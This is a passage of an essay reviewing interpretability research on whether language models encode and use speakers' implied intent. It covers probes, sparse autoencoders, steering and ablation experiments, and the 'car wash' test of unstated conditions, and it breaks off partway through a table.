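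A similar test for implied intent would keep the hint but change the context so that it implies something else. In most settings, "It's a birthday present for my mom" suggests that the sender wants appreciation. After "She taught carpentry for thirty years and checks every joint", it suggests that the sender would like to hear about mistakes. A probe that had only learned to distinguish family matters from professional ones would produce the same output in both cases.

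### Rhetorical questions and the problem of several cues

Kwon's messages follow templates, but in April 2026 Yao and colleagues studied rhetorical questions in real posts. An example of such a question is "Who would ever agree with this?", which usually conveys that nobody would. One dataset contains 4,997 questions from Twitter, each with the tweet that came before it, and the other contains 971 questions from Reddit, which they mainly presented with the surrounding paragraph. People had labelled each question as rhetorical or as a genuine request for information. The main models were Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, both much larger than most of the models in Kwon's study.

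Yao and colleagues report results as *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen rhetorical question gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen genuine one:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋)

Suppose three rhetorical questions score 9, 7 and 4, and two genuine ones score 5 and 2. The rhetorical question scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a rhetorical and a genuine question, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on which cutoff score the researcher chooses to separate the two classes.

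Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached an AUROC of about 0.85 to 0.9 on Twitter and 0.8 to 0.85 on Reddit. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other still reached about 0.7 to 0.8. This could mean that the models have a single internal direction for "this question is rhetorical", and that both probes found it.

But the two probes often ranked different questions highest. Yao and colleagues compared the fifth of examples that each probe scored as most rhetorical. The *Jaccard index* of the two lists, which is the number of examples in both divided by the number in at least one, was often below 0.2. This means that the lists shared less than a third of their examples, while two random lists would share about a fifth. The cosine between the probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was also low, at about 0.2 to 0.4.

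The questions at the top of each list suggest that this is because the two probes learned different cues, each useful on both datasets. The probe trained on Reddit ranked highest a long argument that people overrate themselves, which uses questions such as "But what does it accomplish?" The probe trained on Twitter tended to score short, pointed remarks highly. Among the Reddit posts, it ranked first a paragraph of legal advice that ends with a joke about drinking to make other people more interesting, which the other probe ranked 230th. It ranked second a set of questions about someone's visitation rights that the annotators had labelled as genuine.

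The ranking statistics are weaker evidence for this than the examples. The labels say only whether a question is rhetorical, so training on them doesn't teach a probe to put the rhetorical questions in a meaningful order. About 63 per cent of the Reddit questions are rhetorical, so two probes that separated the classes perfectly but ordered each class at random would have a Jaccard index of about 0.19 for their top fifths and 0.37 for their bottom fifths. Yao and colleagues found similar values when they tested across datasets, often below 0.2 at the top and around 0.3 to 0.4 at the bottom.

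Yao and colleagues take the lower agreement at the top of the lists to mean that rhetorical questions are more varied than genuine ones. On Reddit, it could instead reflect the larger number of rhetorical questions, but that can't explain the same pattern on Twitter, where slightly less than half of the questions are rhetorical. Training two probes on separate halves of one dataset would be a helpful control. If their lists also differed this much, the cause would be training noise rather than a difference in cues.

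Text length may be one of the cues, since both probes gave their highest scores to unusually long texts. The average Reddit passage has 58.5 tokens, but the ten or so that the Reddit probe ranked highest averaged 189, and those that the Twitter probe ranked highest averaged 126. Yao and colleagues instead read the Reddit probe's higher average as a sign that this probe responds to broader argument.

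The study has no bag-of-words baseline. The closest comparison is a test of ModernBERT, a smaller model designed to analyse text rather than generate it. With ModernBERT, the difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of at most 0.65 on Twitter and 0.70 on Reddit, compared with roughly 0.8 in the deeper layers of the large models. A simple probe therefore seems able to extract more information about rhetorical questions from the large models. However, ModernBERT is a weak stand-in for sentence embeddings because Yao and colleagues did not train it to compare meanings.

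A low cosine between two probes' directions is poor evidence, on its own, that the probes measure unrelated things. In the study of rhetorical questions, directions sorted each other's data fairly well even though their cosines were not much higher than the 0.08 to 0.16 Kwon reports between intent and warmth. Kwon's tests of probes trained on warm messages and applied to neutral ones are therefore a more informative control for warmth than the cosines.

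### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the property that its trainer labelled, but a *sparse autoencoder* is trained without labels. This second network learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Researchers then look for features that are active when a text has a certain property. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) did this for 145 linguistic phenomena in English and Chinese, using Llama 3.1 8B. The phenomena include politeness, euphemism, exaggeration and metaphor, but not irony, idiom or implicature.

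For each phenomenon, they collected 50 pairs of sentences, one with the phenomenon and one from which they had removed it with the smallest possible edit. "Her eyes shine like stars", which contains a simile, becomes "Her eyes shine". They then rated each feature on two probabilities and combined them:

Sufficiency: PS = P(on with the phenomenon | off without it)

Necessity: PN = P(off without the phenomenon | on with it)

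Combined score: 2 · PS · PN / (PS + PN)

The combined score is high only if both probabilities are high. For pragmatic phenomena in English, the selected features averaged 0.77 for sufficiency, 0.83 for necessity and 0.79 combined, about the same as the scores for grammar and word meaning. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because Jing and colleagues used the same sentence pairs to choose the features and to score them.

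A larger difficulty is that their pairs change the wording of a sentence while keeping its content as constant as possible. A feature that responds to the word "like" would therefore get an excellent score for simile. Finding a feature for what a speaker means would require pairs with the same words but different intended meanings, as with Juan's two replies.

More promisingly, they also found that English and Chinese shared more features for pragmatic phenomena and word meaning than for grammar and word forms. Since the two languages have few words in common, a shared feature can't depend on one particular English word, but it could still respond to a word and its translation, such as "please" and its Chinese equivalent.

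The other result concerns a sentence that calls the sun a fire without naming the sun. At layer 6, the feature for fire was active and the one for the sun was not. By layer 15, the fire feature had weakened and the sun feature was active. This is as close as any of these studies comes to showing an intended reading displace a literal one. But it is a single example, and the rest of the sentence might suggest the sun even without the metaphor. The same words in a story about a real fire would make a good control.

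These features correspond only roughly to particular layers. Jing and colleagues placed discourse and politeness mainly in layers 9 to 16, and figures of speech such as personification in layers 17 to 31. But metaphor appears in both layers 3 to 8 and layers 17 to 31, and politeness also appears in layers 17 to 31.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They examined features that other researchers' methods would select as signs of reasoning, because these features are much more active in worked-out solutions than in other text. Inserting a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into text that contained no reasoning was enough to activate between 45 and 90 per cent of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the remaining features they examined, a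 language model found other counterexamples, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but switched the feature off, and none of the features passed every test.

Ma and colleagues trace the problem partly to sparsity itself. They model the hidden state for a piece of reasoning as a fixed cue plus a part that varies from text to text:

h = a · v₁ + b · g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue, which might be a word like "wait", and g is spread at random over many other directions. A common kind of sparse autoencoder is trained with a penalty of λ times the total size of its entries. In the simplest case, this penalty sets entries smaller than λ/2 to zero and shrinks the rest by λ/2.

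Suppose the cue has size 1, the varying part has a total length of about 1 spread over 100 directions, and λ is 0.4. The cue shrinks to 0.8. The entries of the varying part are typically around 0.1, so nearly all of them shrink to zero, and about 1 per cent of the varying part's squared length remains.

This is a simplified model, and Ma and colleagues did not study pragmatics, but the same problem seems likely to arise with implied meaning. Juan can turn down an invitation in many ways, some of which use the word "unfortunately". A sparse autoencoder might keep a feature for that word and lose most of what the refusals have in common. A quick way to check whether a feature tracks the word or the refusal would be to insert "unfortunately" into an acceptance, as in "Unfortunately I'll be late, but I'll be there".

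### Idioms, irony and "some"

Idioms let researchers look for two readings of the same words. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The next word could be "sick", which fits dying, or "angry", which fits kicking a container. They compared the model's hidden states with sentence embeddings of figurative and literal paraphrases. At the word "because", directly after the idiom, the hidden states matched the figurative paraphrases better from about layer 4 on.

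When Oh and colleagues disabled parts of the first few layers, literal continuations became more likely, and other experiments indicated that the model keeps both the literal and figurative readings available. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) also places the change to a figurative meaning in the early layers. This shows that a hidden state can hold a meaning that the separate words lack. But a model can learn "kick the bucket" as a vocabulary item, whereas "I have to work" has no stored meaning of refusal, so a model has to infer the refusal from Esther's question.

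Irony would be a better test, but there seems to be very little work on it in hidden states. A method from robotics could help. *Emo-H2A* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) controls a robot's facial expressions with a scale from unpleasant to pleasant. It builds the scale by taking the vectors a language model uses to produce words and subtracting the average for 50 very unpleasant words from the average for 50 very pleasant ones. No one has to label ironic sentences, so the scale can't pick up the quirks of an irony dataset.

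A researcher could take the reading after Simon tells Lara that her dress is the perfect length, in one version of the story where the dress fits and another where it is far too long. A lower reading in the second version could mean that the story changed how the model processed the compliment, but the bad situation might also lower the reading by itself. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher would also need a version in which the dress is too long and Simon says something neutral.

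There also seem to be no probing studies of scalar implicature. A probe trained to distinguish "some" sentences that imply "not all" from sentences with "all" would mostly detect the word "some". It could also detect the prior belief in "not all" that *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* found in some models. A better experiment would use "Some of the letters had checks inside" in every example and vary whether the speaker had opened all the letters. The researcher would then test the probe on stories that convey the same thing without the word "all", for instance by mentioning a pile of sealed envelopes, to check that it hadn't just learned to detect that word.

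## Changing the hidden states to see whether the intent is used

A probe may detect from a model's hidden states that Juan is turning down Esther's invitation, yet the model may not use that information to produce its answer. Each layer passes thousands of numbers to the next, and later layers may respond to only some of the patterns in them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, points out that later layers may never use the property a probe detects.

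### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the information a probe uses with the information a model relies on. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to each. The two rankings shared only about 12 per cent of their top features.

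Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. In a stricter test, the researchers chose a smaller set of features using half of the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12 per cent of answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5 per cent. Much of what the probe uses therefore has little effect on the answer, though the contrast is less sharp in the stricter test.

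A model's answer can also depend on hidden states from which a probe recovers little. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. Changing the states for the objects in the middle layers affected the answer, even though a probe could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the objects' states, but changing those states no longer affected the answer.

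A model can also use information in the wrong way. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their further-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers didn't, and often ranked the AI texts as more human than the human ones. Laubrock explains this with a distinction from psychology between a judge's *sensitivity*, how well their answers separate two kinds of case, and their *criterion*, how readily they give one answer rather than the other. A general lean towards "human" is a matter of criterion and would affect both kinds of text alike, so it can't reverse their order. The same distinction will matter for chatbots that offer too much feedback.

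### Harding's three criteria

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for saying that hidden states represent a property.

| Criterion | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The hidden states carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property on new examples |
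| Use | The model uses this information to do its task | Removing the information makes the answers worse |
| Misrepresentation | A hidden state can be wrong about the property | Correcting the state in a failed case improves the answer |

It is hard to test whether a model uses information about a speaker's intent. The change to the hidden states has to remove that information for every plausible probe, because the model may not extract it in the same way as the probe that found it. The change also has to leave other information intact and make the answers worse in the expected way. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 95 per cent after Juan's reply. If researchers remove the information that Juan is refusing, the model should split its probability between "no" and "yes". If its answer switches from "no" to "nope", they have changed something else. Harding accepts that real experiments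 can only approximate this standard, and suggests comparing each change with random changes of the same size.

To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that the model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it wrongly represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, editing the hidden state so that it represents "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

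*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation from the three criteria. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers misrepresentation redundant for its purposes. But the criterion seems worth keeping for implied meaning, because a model that mistakes Juan's refusal for an acceptance has a different problem from one that encodes the refusal correctly and still gives the wrong answer.

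Most of the probing experiments described so far, including Yao and colleagues' work on rhetorical questions, meet only the information criterion. Oh and colleagues came closer to testing use when they disabled parts of a model's early layers to see how that changed its interpretation of idioms.

### Adding a direction and removing it

Two simple interventions start from a direction d in the hidden states, such as the one a probe finds. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which applies them to the language a model writes in, gives formulas that amount to these:

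Steering: h′ = h + α · d

Ablation: h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

The vector d has length 1, μ is the average hidden state, and α sets how far steering moves the state along d. In the earlier example with two-number hidden states, refusals averaged (3, 1) and acceptances (1, 1), so d is (1, 0) and μ is (2, 1). Ablation turns the state (2.5, 4) into (2, 4). The second number stays the same, but the probe can no longer classify the state as a refusal or an acceptance. Steering the original state with α at −1 gives (1.5, 4), which the probe labels an acceptance.

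Steering can show that adding a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation shows whether the behaviour depends on that direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used both methods to study a behaviour it calls derailing. After steering had produced the behaviour, the researchers removed the direction at all 80 layers, because later layers can restore it if it is removed only at an earlier one. Derailed responses fell from 21 in 50 to 9 in one test, and from 23 in 50 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but preserved the behaviour.

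This kind of control is essential when researchers start from a model's failures, because almost any disturbance can then raise its score. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) used 42 yes/no questions about cause and effect that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly. Replacing the last token's hidden state with one from a randomly chosen question corrected 13 of the answers.

Failed interventions are hard to interpret too. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a classifier could predict from an agent's hidden states how settled its choice of action was. But pushing those states towards a particular action produced that action only 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than a random push did. The agent may not use this information, or the researchers may have pushed at the wrong layer or in the wrong direction.

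The available steering work on irony concerns how models write. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) found directions for irony and sarcasm by comparing figurative sentences with literal image captions, then used them to make models produce irony and sarcasm. A direction found this way may partly capture the difference between captions and other text. Steering what a model writes also can't show whether the model uses what it encodes about someone else's irony.

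### Steering a model towards recognition

As well as probing the models that respond to people sharing a finished project, Kwon steered them. A reply to someone who wants recognition counted as appropriate if it offered no feedback, criticism or help. Kwon scored replies by checking the first 40 tokens against a list of telltale phrases. In a sample of 60 replies, the scores matched the majority judgement of three human raters 88 per cent of the time.

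| Model | Appropriate replies by default | When steered towards recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The probe had identified the sender's intent perfectly in all six models, but the first three often offered feedback that nobody had asked for. In a typical reply, a Qwen model offered to read the sender's short story "and provide feedback". A weakness in the messages may also contribute to such replies. The sender mentions a story or a birdhouse without including it, so a model has little to praise, and offering to look at the work is a fairly natural response.

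Kwon first tried steering with the difference between the average hidden states for the two intents at layer 24, where the probe worked best, but this tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon then switched to the weights of the logistic regression and searched for a better layer, settling on layer 30 for Qwen2.5-3B. It isn't clear which change improved the results. At full strength, the added vector was as long as an average hidden state at that layer, and beyond that the model's text began to break down. At half strength, 82 per cent of replies were appropriate.

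Searching for the best layer can inflate a result, so Kwon repeated the search in two models using half of the objects and measured the effect on the other half. The share of appropriate replies still rose from 70 to 100 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B and from 53 to 87 per cent in Llama.

An explicit prompt about the sender's intent worked about as well as steering, raising Qwen2.5-3B's appropriate replies to 93 per cent. Combining the two gave 100 per cent. A vague prompt to "consider what this person is looking for" lowered the figure from 65 to 45 per cent. Kwon suggests that the model took the vague prompt as permission to help. If the model had worked out the intent but merely failed to pay attention to it, one might have expected this prompt to improve its replies.

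Kwon also compared the layers at which the probe worked with those at which steering did.

| Model and layer | Probe accuracy | Appropriate replies when steered at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 11 | 76% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 24 | 100% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 28 | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, layer 33 | 98% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 10 | 99% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 14 | 100% | 83% |
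| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 21 | 100% | 85% |

In Qwen2.5-3B, steering had almost no effect at layer 24, where the intent was already fully decodable, but worked perfectly four layers later. The delay is less clear in Llama. Steering at layer 10 raised appropriate replies from about 34 in 60 to 46. Kwon doesn't count this as a success because the confidence interval overlaps with the one for unsteered replies, but overlapping intervals don't show that two rates are the same.

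### Does the intent really go unused?

Kwon concludes that the models represent the intent but often discard it when they reply. The delay between layers is weak evidence for this because, as Kwon acknowledges, many features become decodable before steering on them works, including features that models act on. One would need to run the same comparison on an intent that the model already acts on.

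A bigger problem for the conclusion is that the models' ordinary replies already depended on what senders had written about their wishes. The two Qwen models that did badly offered feedback to 35 and 40 per cent of senders who wanted recognition, but to nearly 80 per cent of those who asked for an evaluation. For Llama, the figures were 43 and 68 per cent. In Laubrock's terms, these models have some sensitivity to the intent but a low threshold for offering feedback. Steering may have made up for that threshold by strengthening a signal that the models were already using.

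Testing this would require removing the direction, which none of Kwon's experiments did. If the models use the intent that the probe detects, removing the direction should bring the two rates of feedback closer together, and if they don't, both rates should stay the same. Without that test, Kwon's work meets Harding's criterion for information but not the one for use. Steering pushes the state towards the sender's true intent and improves the reply, which resembles Harding's test for misrepresentation, but the probe was already reading the intent correctly, so there was no obvious error to correct.

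Kwon's random-direction control gives the steering result some support, though the margin is narrow. On 24 messages, Qwen2.5-3B offered feedback 17 times when steered towards evaluation and 3 times when steered towards recognition, a difference of 14. The largest difference from any of 48 random directions was 13. For Qwen2.5-7B, the steering difference was 16 and the largest random difference was 15. For Llama, steering only tied with the best random direction in the same test, although it did better than random when Kwon allowed longer replies.

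Longer replies had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B, the model with the main result. When it could write 100 tokens instead of 45, it offered feedback in 17 of 24 replies even while Kwon steered it towards recognition. The difference between the two steering directions fell to 4, compared with up to 12 for random directions. The rise to 98 per cent is therefore a change in how the model begins its replies. Qwen2.5-7B's change lasted longer and was just as large when Kwon ignored the first sentence.

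Steering also suppressed criticism that people had asked for. When Kwon pushed the models towards recognition on messages such as "Be blunt", the share of replies with feedback fell from 77 to 7 per cent in one Qwen model, from 80 to 12 in the other, and from 68 to 42 in Llama. The direction may simply control how much feedback a model gives. Kwon argues against this because the direction is nearly perpendicular to another that separates replies with feedback from those without it, with cosines of 0.09 to 0.13.

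But Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give another reason not to rely on a low cosine. If some change to a hidden state has no effect on the output, one can add it to any steering vector and get a vector that points elsewhere but works the same way. For small pushes:

Change in output ≈ α · J · v

Here v is the steering vector and J describes how the output responds to each number in the hidden state. If J · v₀ = 0, adding v₀ to v doesn't change its effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, two of the models Kwon steered. For traits such as politeness, they found pairs of vectors with cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 that had similar effects. These experiments are less convincing than the algebra, because two vectors that both do almost nothing would also have similar effects. But the algebra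 alone shows that two nearly perpendicular directions could control the same behaviour.

The loss of requested criticism is also consistent with both explanations. If the direction encodes what the sender wants, pushing it towards recognition should make the model treat everyone as wanting recognition, including people who asked for criticism. If the direction only controls feedback, the same push would remove the criticism directly. A better test would be to steer the model and then ask it what the sender wanted. The answer should change if steering altered the encoded intent, but not if it only suppressed feedback.

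Steering failed on another contrast, between people who want support with a difficulty and people who want help solving it. Pushing towards support reduced unwanted solutions, but random directions had effects at least as large. In Qwen2.5-3B, the difference between steering one way and the other was 6, compared with up to 19 for a random direction. In Phi-3.5-mini, it was 11, compared with up to 16. This contrast matters because the sender never states the intent, so it is closer to Juan's reply than "Be blunt" is. Kwon treats the steering as a null result and claims only that the probe can decode the intent.

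Steering did work for messages from people who want to vent rather than get advice, raising the share of Qwen2.5-3B's replies that were appropriate from 70 to 98 per cent. But those senders say outright that they aren't looking for advice. Kwon's evidence that steering along an intent's direction can change a reply therefore comes mainly from intents that the sender states.

### Reasoning about minds or general ability

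Grice argued that hearers work out implied meanings by reasoning about what a speaker believes and wants. If so, a model might use the same internal mechanisms for implied meaning and for stories about people's beliefs. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Emergent Social World Models*, first by comparing scores and then by switching off parts of models.

Researchers gave 48 open models 16 tests of pragmatics and 22 tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out other people's mental states. Average scores on the two sets correlated at 0.68. After allowing for a model's size and training, theory-of-mind scores were also a better predictor of pragmatics scores than tests of grammar and of whether one sentence follows from another. But better models tend to do better at everything, and the analysis didn't compare theory of mind with other kinds of reasoning, so the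 correlation could come from general ability rather than shared reasoning about minds.

The ablation experiments used 20 of the models and borrowed a method from brain imaging. The researchers looked for *units*, single numbers in a layer's output, that respond differently to stories that require reasoning about minds. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl, Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out, and the model has to say where he will look. A control story concerns a printed bus schedule that is now out of date. For each unit, the researchers compared its average value a just before the model answers:

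t = (a_mind − a_control) / √(s²_mind / n_mind + s²_control / n_control)

Here s² is the variance of the unit's values across stories, and n is the number of stories. A large t means the unit reliably distinguishes the two kinds. The researchers set the most responsive units to zero, up to 1 per cent of the total, and tested the model again. As a control, they set the same number of the least responsive units to zero.

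They repeated this with several sets of stories and several ways of selecting units. The table shows some of the results and the average over all eight versions. The numbers are drops in log-odds, so a drop of 0.30 would take a model from 60 to about 53 per cent correct. An asterisk means that the 95 per cent credible interval excludes zero.

| Stories used to find the units | Drop in pragmatics | Drop beyond the control ablation | Drop in general language tasks |
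|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs in economic games | 0.58* | 0.50* | 0.36* |
| False beliefs and desires | 0.39* | 0.22* | 0.20 |
| Irony and deceit | 0.23* | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Harmful intentions | 0.16* | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Average of all eight versions | 0.30* | 0.07* | 0.13 |

On average, ablating the theory-of-mind units hurt performance on pragmatics more than ablating the control units did, as the researchers had predicted. But this difference accounted for only 0.07 of the 0.30 drop, so the control ablation must have caused a drop of about 0.23. Most of the harm apparently came from switching off units, regardless of which ones.

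The theory-of-mind ablation also lowered pragmatics scores by 0.17 more than general language scores, but the credible interval for that difference runs from −0.07 to 0.41, so the results don't establish that these units matter more for implied meaning than for language in general. The units from the economic games had by far the largest effect on pragmatics, and were the only ones that credibly harmed general language.

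The irony and deceit stories seem closest to pragmatics, yet ablating the units found with them did no more damage than the control ablation. Tsvilodub and colleagues call this puzzling, but the design of the task may explain it. The model had to label a remark in each story as literal, deceitful, ironic or meaningless. The correct answer was always "deceitful" or "ironic" for the target stories and "literal" or "meaningless" for the control stories. Since the researchers measured the units just before the answer, they may have found units that help produce those words. Many of the units were in the last layers, which fits this explanation.

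A further test on 13 models suggests a more specific explanation than reasoning about minds. The researchers told the models what was in several boxes and asked what one of them contained. Ablating units found with the false-belief stories or the economic games hurt performance on this *entity tracking* task about as much as it hurt theory of mind and pragmatics. The effects on analogical reasoning were smaller or less consistent. A reader of the story about Tom has to remember where the keys were and where they are now, and a reader of a dialogue has to remember who said what. The units may support this kind of tracking, which is needed for reasoning about minds but doesn't itself involve them.

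The researchers call their evidence for shared social reasoning suggestive, and acknowledge that the tasks probably share entity tracking too. More general abilities currently explain the ablation results at least as well as shared social reasoning does. They account for the harm to entity tracking and for the lack of a clear difference from general language. The failure of the irony and deceit units is also hard to explain if the mechanism is devoted to understanding speakers.

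This study tests use more directly than Kwon's, because it removes units and measures what the model can no longer do. But those units distinguish stories about minds from other stories, and there is no evidence that they encode what a particular speaker means. Harding's criteria require evidence that the same hidden states both encode that meaning and are used by the model. For Juan, researchers would need to find a direction that distinguishes his refusals from his acceptances when the words are the same, then remove it. If the model uses that direction, it should no longer answer reliably whether he is coming to the party, but should still answer correctly that he has to work and what is in each box.

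## Requests that leave a necessary condition unsaid

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told the chatbots Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that they wanted to wash their car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* repeated the question with more models. On the first try, 42 of the 53 chose walking, and only 5 chose driving ten times out of ten. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5 per cent correctly chose driving. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one model's answer that starting and parking the car would take longer than walking, which would be a good reason to walk on almost any errand that didn't require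 the car.

### How this differs from an implicature

When Juan tells Esther that he has to work, he wants her to understand that he isn't coming. The person with the dirty car doesn't intend anyone to infer that the car must be at the car wash, and has probably never thought about it. That condition follows from their goal and from how car washes work.

The essay *The Car Wash Test* argues that a model needs only Grice's maxims here. If the speaker mentions nothing unusual, the hearer should assume that the speaker has the car with them, that it runs and that they want it washed nearby. The maxims help with those assumptions, since a speaker whose car was already at the car wash would probably have said so. But no maxim supplies the fact that a car wash can only wash cars that are there. The maxims may even mislead the hearer into taking both options seriously, because people seldom offer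 a choice when one option is pointless.

The condition does resemble an implicature in one respect, since further information can remove it. If the speaker only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking makes sense. A fair test therefore needs both errands, washing the car and buying the card, just as a test of irony needs sincere remarks.

### How much the distance counts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured the pull of the distance in seven open models. They compared the probabilities of the two answers:

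s = ln p(walk) − ln p(drive)

A score above zero means walking is more likely than driving. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, and each extra nat multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.72. At a score of 2, walking is about seven times as likely as driving.

The researchers varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that applies the condition should favour driving to the car wash at every distance. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, already favoured driving at 10 metres. The other six favoured walking until the distance reached between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, then switched to driving. In all seven models, the car-wash scores rose and fell with the coffee-shop scores but were 2 to 10 nats lower on average. The need to bring the car therefore shifted the scores towards driving, but the models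 still weighed it against distance when it should have decided the answer.

The first version of the study, from March 2026, made the stronger claim that the distance had 8.7 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. That figure came from comparing the effect of drastically changing the distance, to 100 kilometres, with the effect of changing the goal to buying a coffee. Milder changes gave ratios as low as 0.5, and the revised version treats the ratio only as a rough ranking.

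Li, Zhang and colleagues also built a benchmark of 500 prompts from about 140 everyday scenarios. In each scenario, a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with an unstated condition. For example, a sofa may be too heavy to carry home, or a gas station may not repair tyres. Fourteen models answered every prompt ten times, and a prompt counted as correct only if all ten answers were right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 74.6 per cent.

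That score covers both prompts in which the condition applies and prompts in which it doesn't. On those where it applied, Gemini got 84.5 per cent right, and 90.9 per cent of its individual answers were correct. Conditions that require something to be present, like the car wash's, were the hardest. The 14 models averaged 62 per cent of individual answers correct on these, compared with between 82 and 93 per cent on the other kinds.

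Twelve of the 14 models did worse after the researchers removed the condition, by as much as 39 points. In one scenario, the speaker wants a gift card from the car wash counter instead of a wash, so the correct answer becomes "walk". Wrongly answering "drive" here is much less serious than wrongly answering "walk" in the original scenario, because someone who drives five minutes for a gift card loses very little, while someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed.

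### Four versions of each scenario

In a follow-up, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tried to separate the two errors. They tested 14 models on 100 scenarios, each in four versions.

| Version | What it would look like for the car wash | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The speaker wants the car washed | Drive |
| Removed | The speaker wants a gift card from the counter | Walk |
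| Explicit | As in Active, plus a sentence saying the car has to be there | Drive |
| Neutral sentence | As in Active, plus an irrelevant sentence of similar length | Drive |

The irrelevant sentence is a control. If it helped as much as the explicit one, stating the condition would have worked merely by adding text. These are the percentages of correct answers for half of the models:

| Model | Active | Removed | Explicit | Neutral sentence |
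|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6 | 60.4 | 92.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7 | 77.9 | 91.0 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 93.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.2 | 76.5 | 94.4 | 69.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6 | 87.2 | 85.7 | 62.7 |

Li, Krishnan and Padman count a model as over-applying the condition if it scores at least 10 points higher on Active than on Removed. Seven models met this threshold, including Llama, Claude and Gemini. The two GPT-OSS models showed the reverse pattern, which they call under-activation, and they classed the other five as balanced.

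These labels depend only on the difference between two scores, so a model that answered at random would count as balanced. Qwen3-14B misses the condition as often as GPT-OSS-20B, which is labeled as under-applying it, but Qwen3-14B counts as balanced because it also makes more of the opposite error.

The benefit of stating the condition is also smaller than it looks. The reported benefit is the explicit-sentence score minus the neutral-sentence score, which is 29 points for Llama. But adding the neutral sentence lowered accuracy in all 14 models, and for Llama this drop accounts for 16 of the 29 points.

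The labels don't seem to be stable across items either. For the revised version of their study, Li, Zhang and colleagues compared 100 of the benchmark's older Removed prompts with the originals and found an average length difference of 10.2 words. They wrote 100 new scenarios in which a single fact changes, the length differs by at most two words, and at least four of five raters prefer the expected answer each time. In July 2026 they tested ten models on these pairs, and all ten did better with the condition than without it. GPT-OSS-120B, an under-applier in the follow-up, scored 87 per cent with the condition and 76 without. GPT-5.4, which had been labelled balanced, scored 92 per cent with it and 69 without.

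### Testing whether the model knows the condition

The follow-up's main claim concerns what happens inside the models. Li, Krishnan and Padman set four tests for Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

| Test | What passing requires | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
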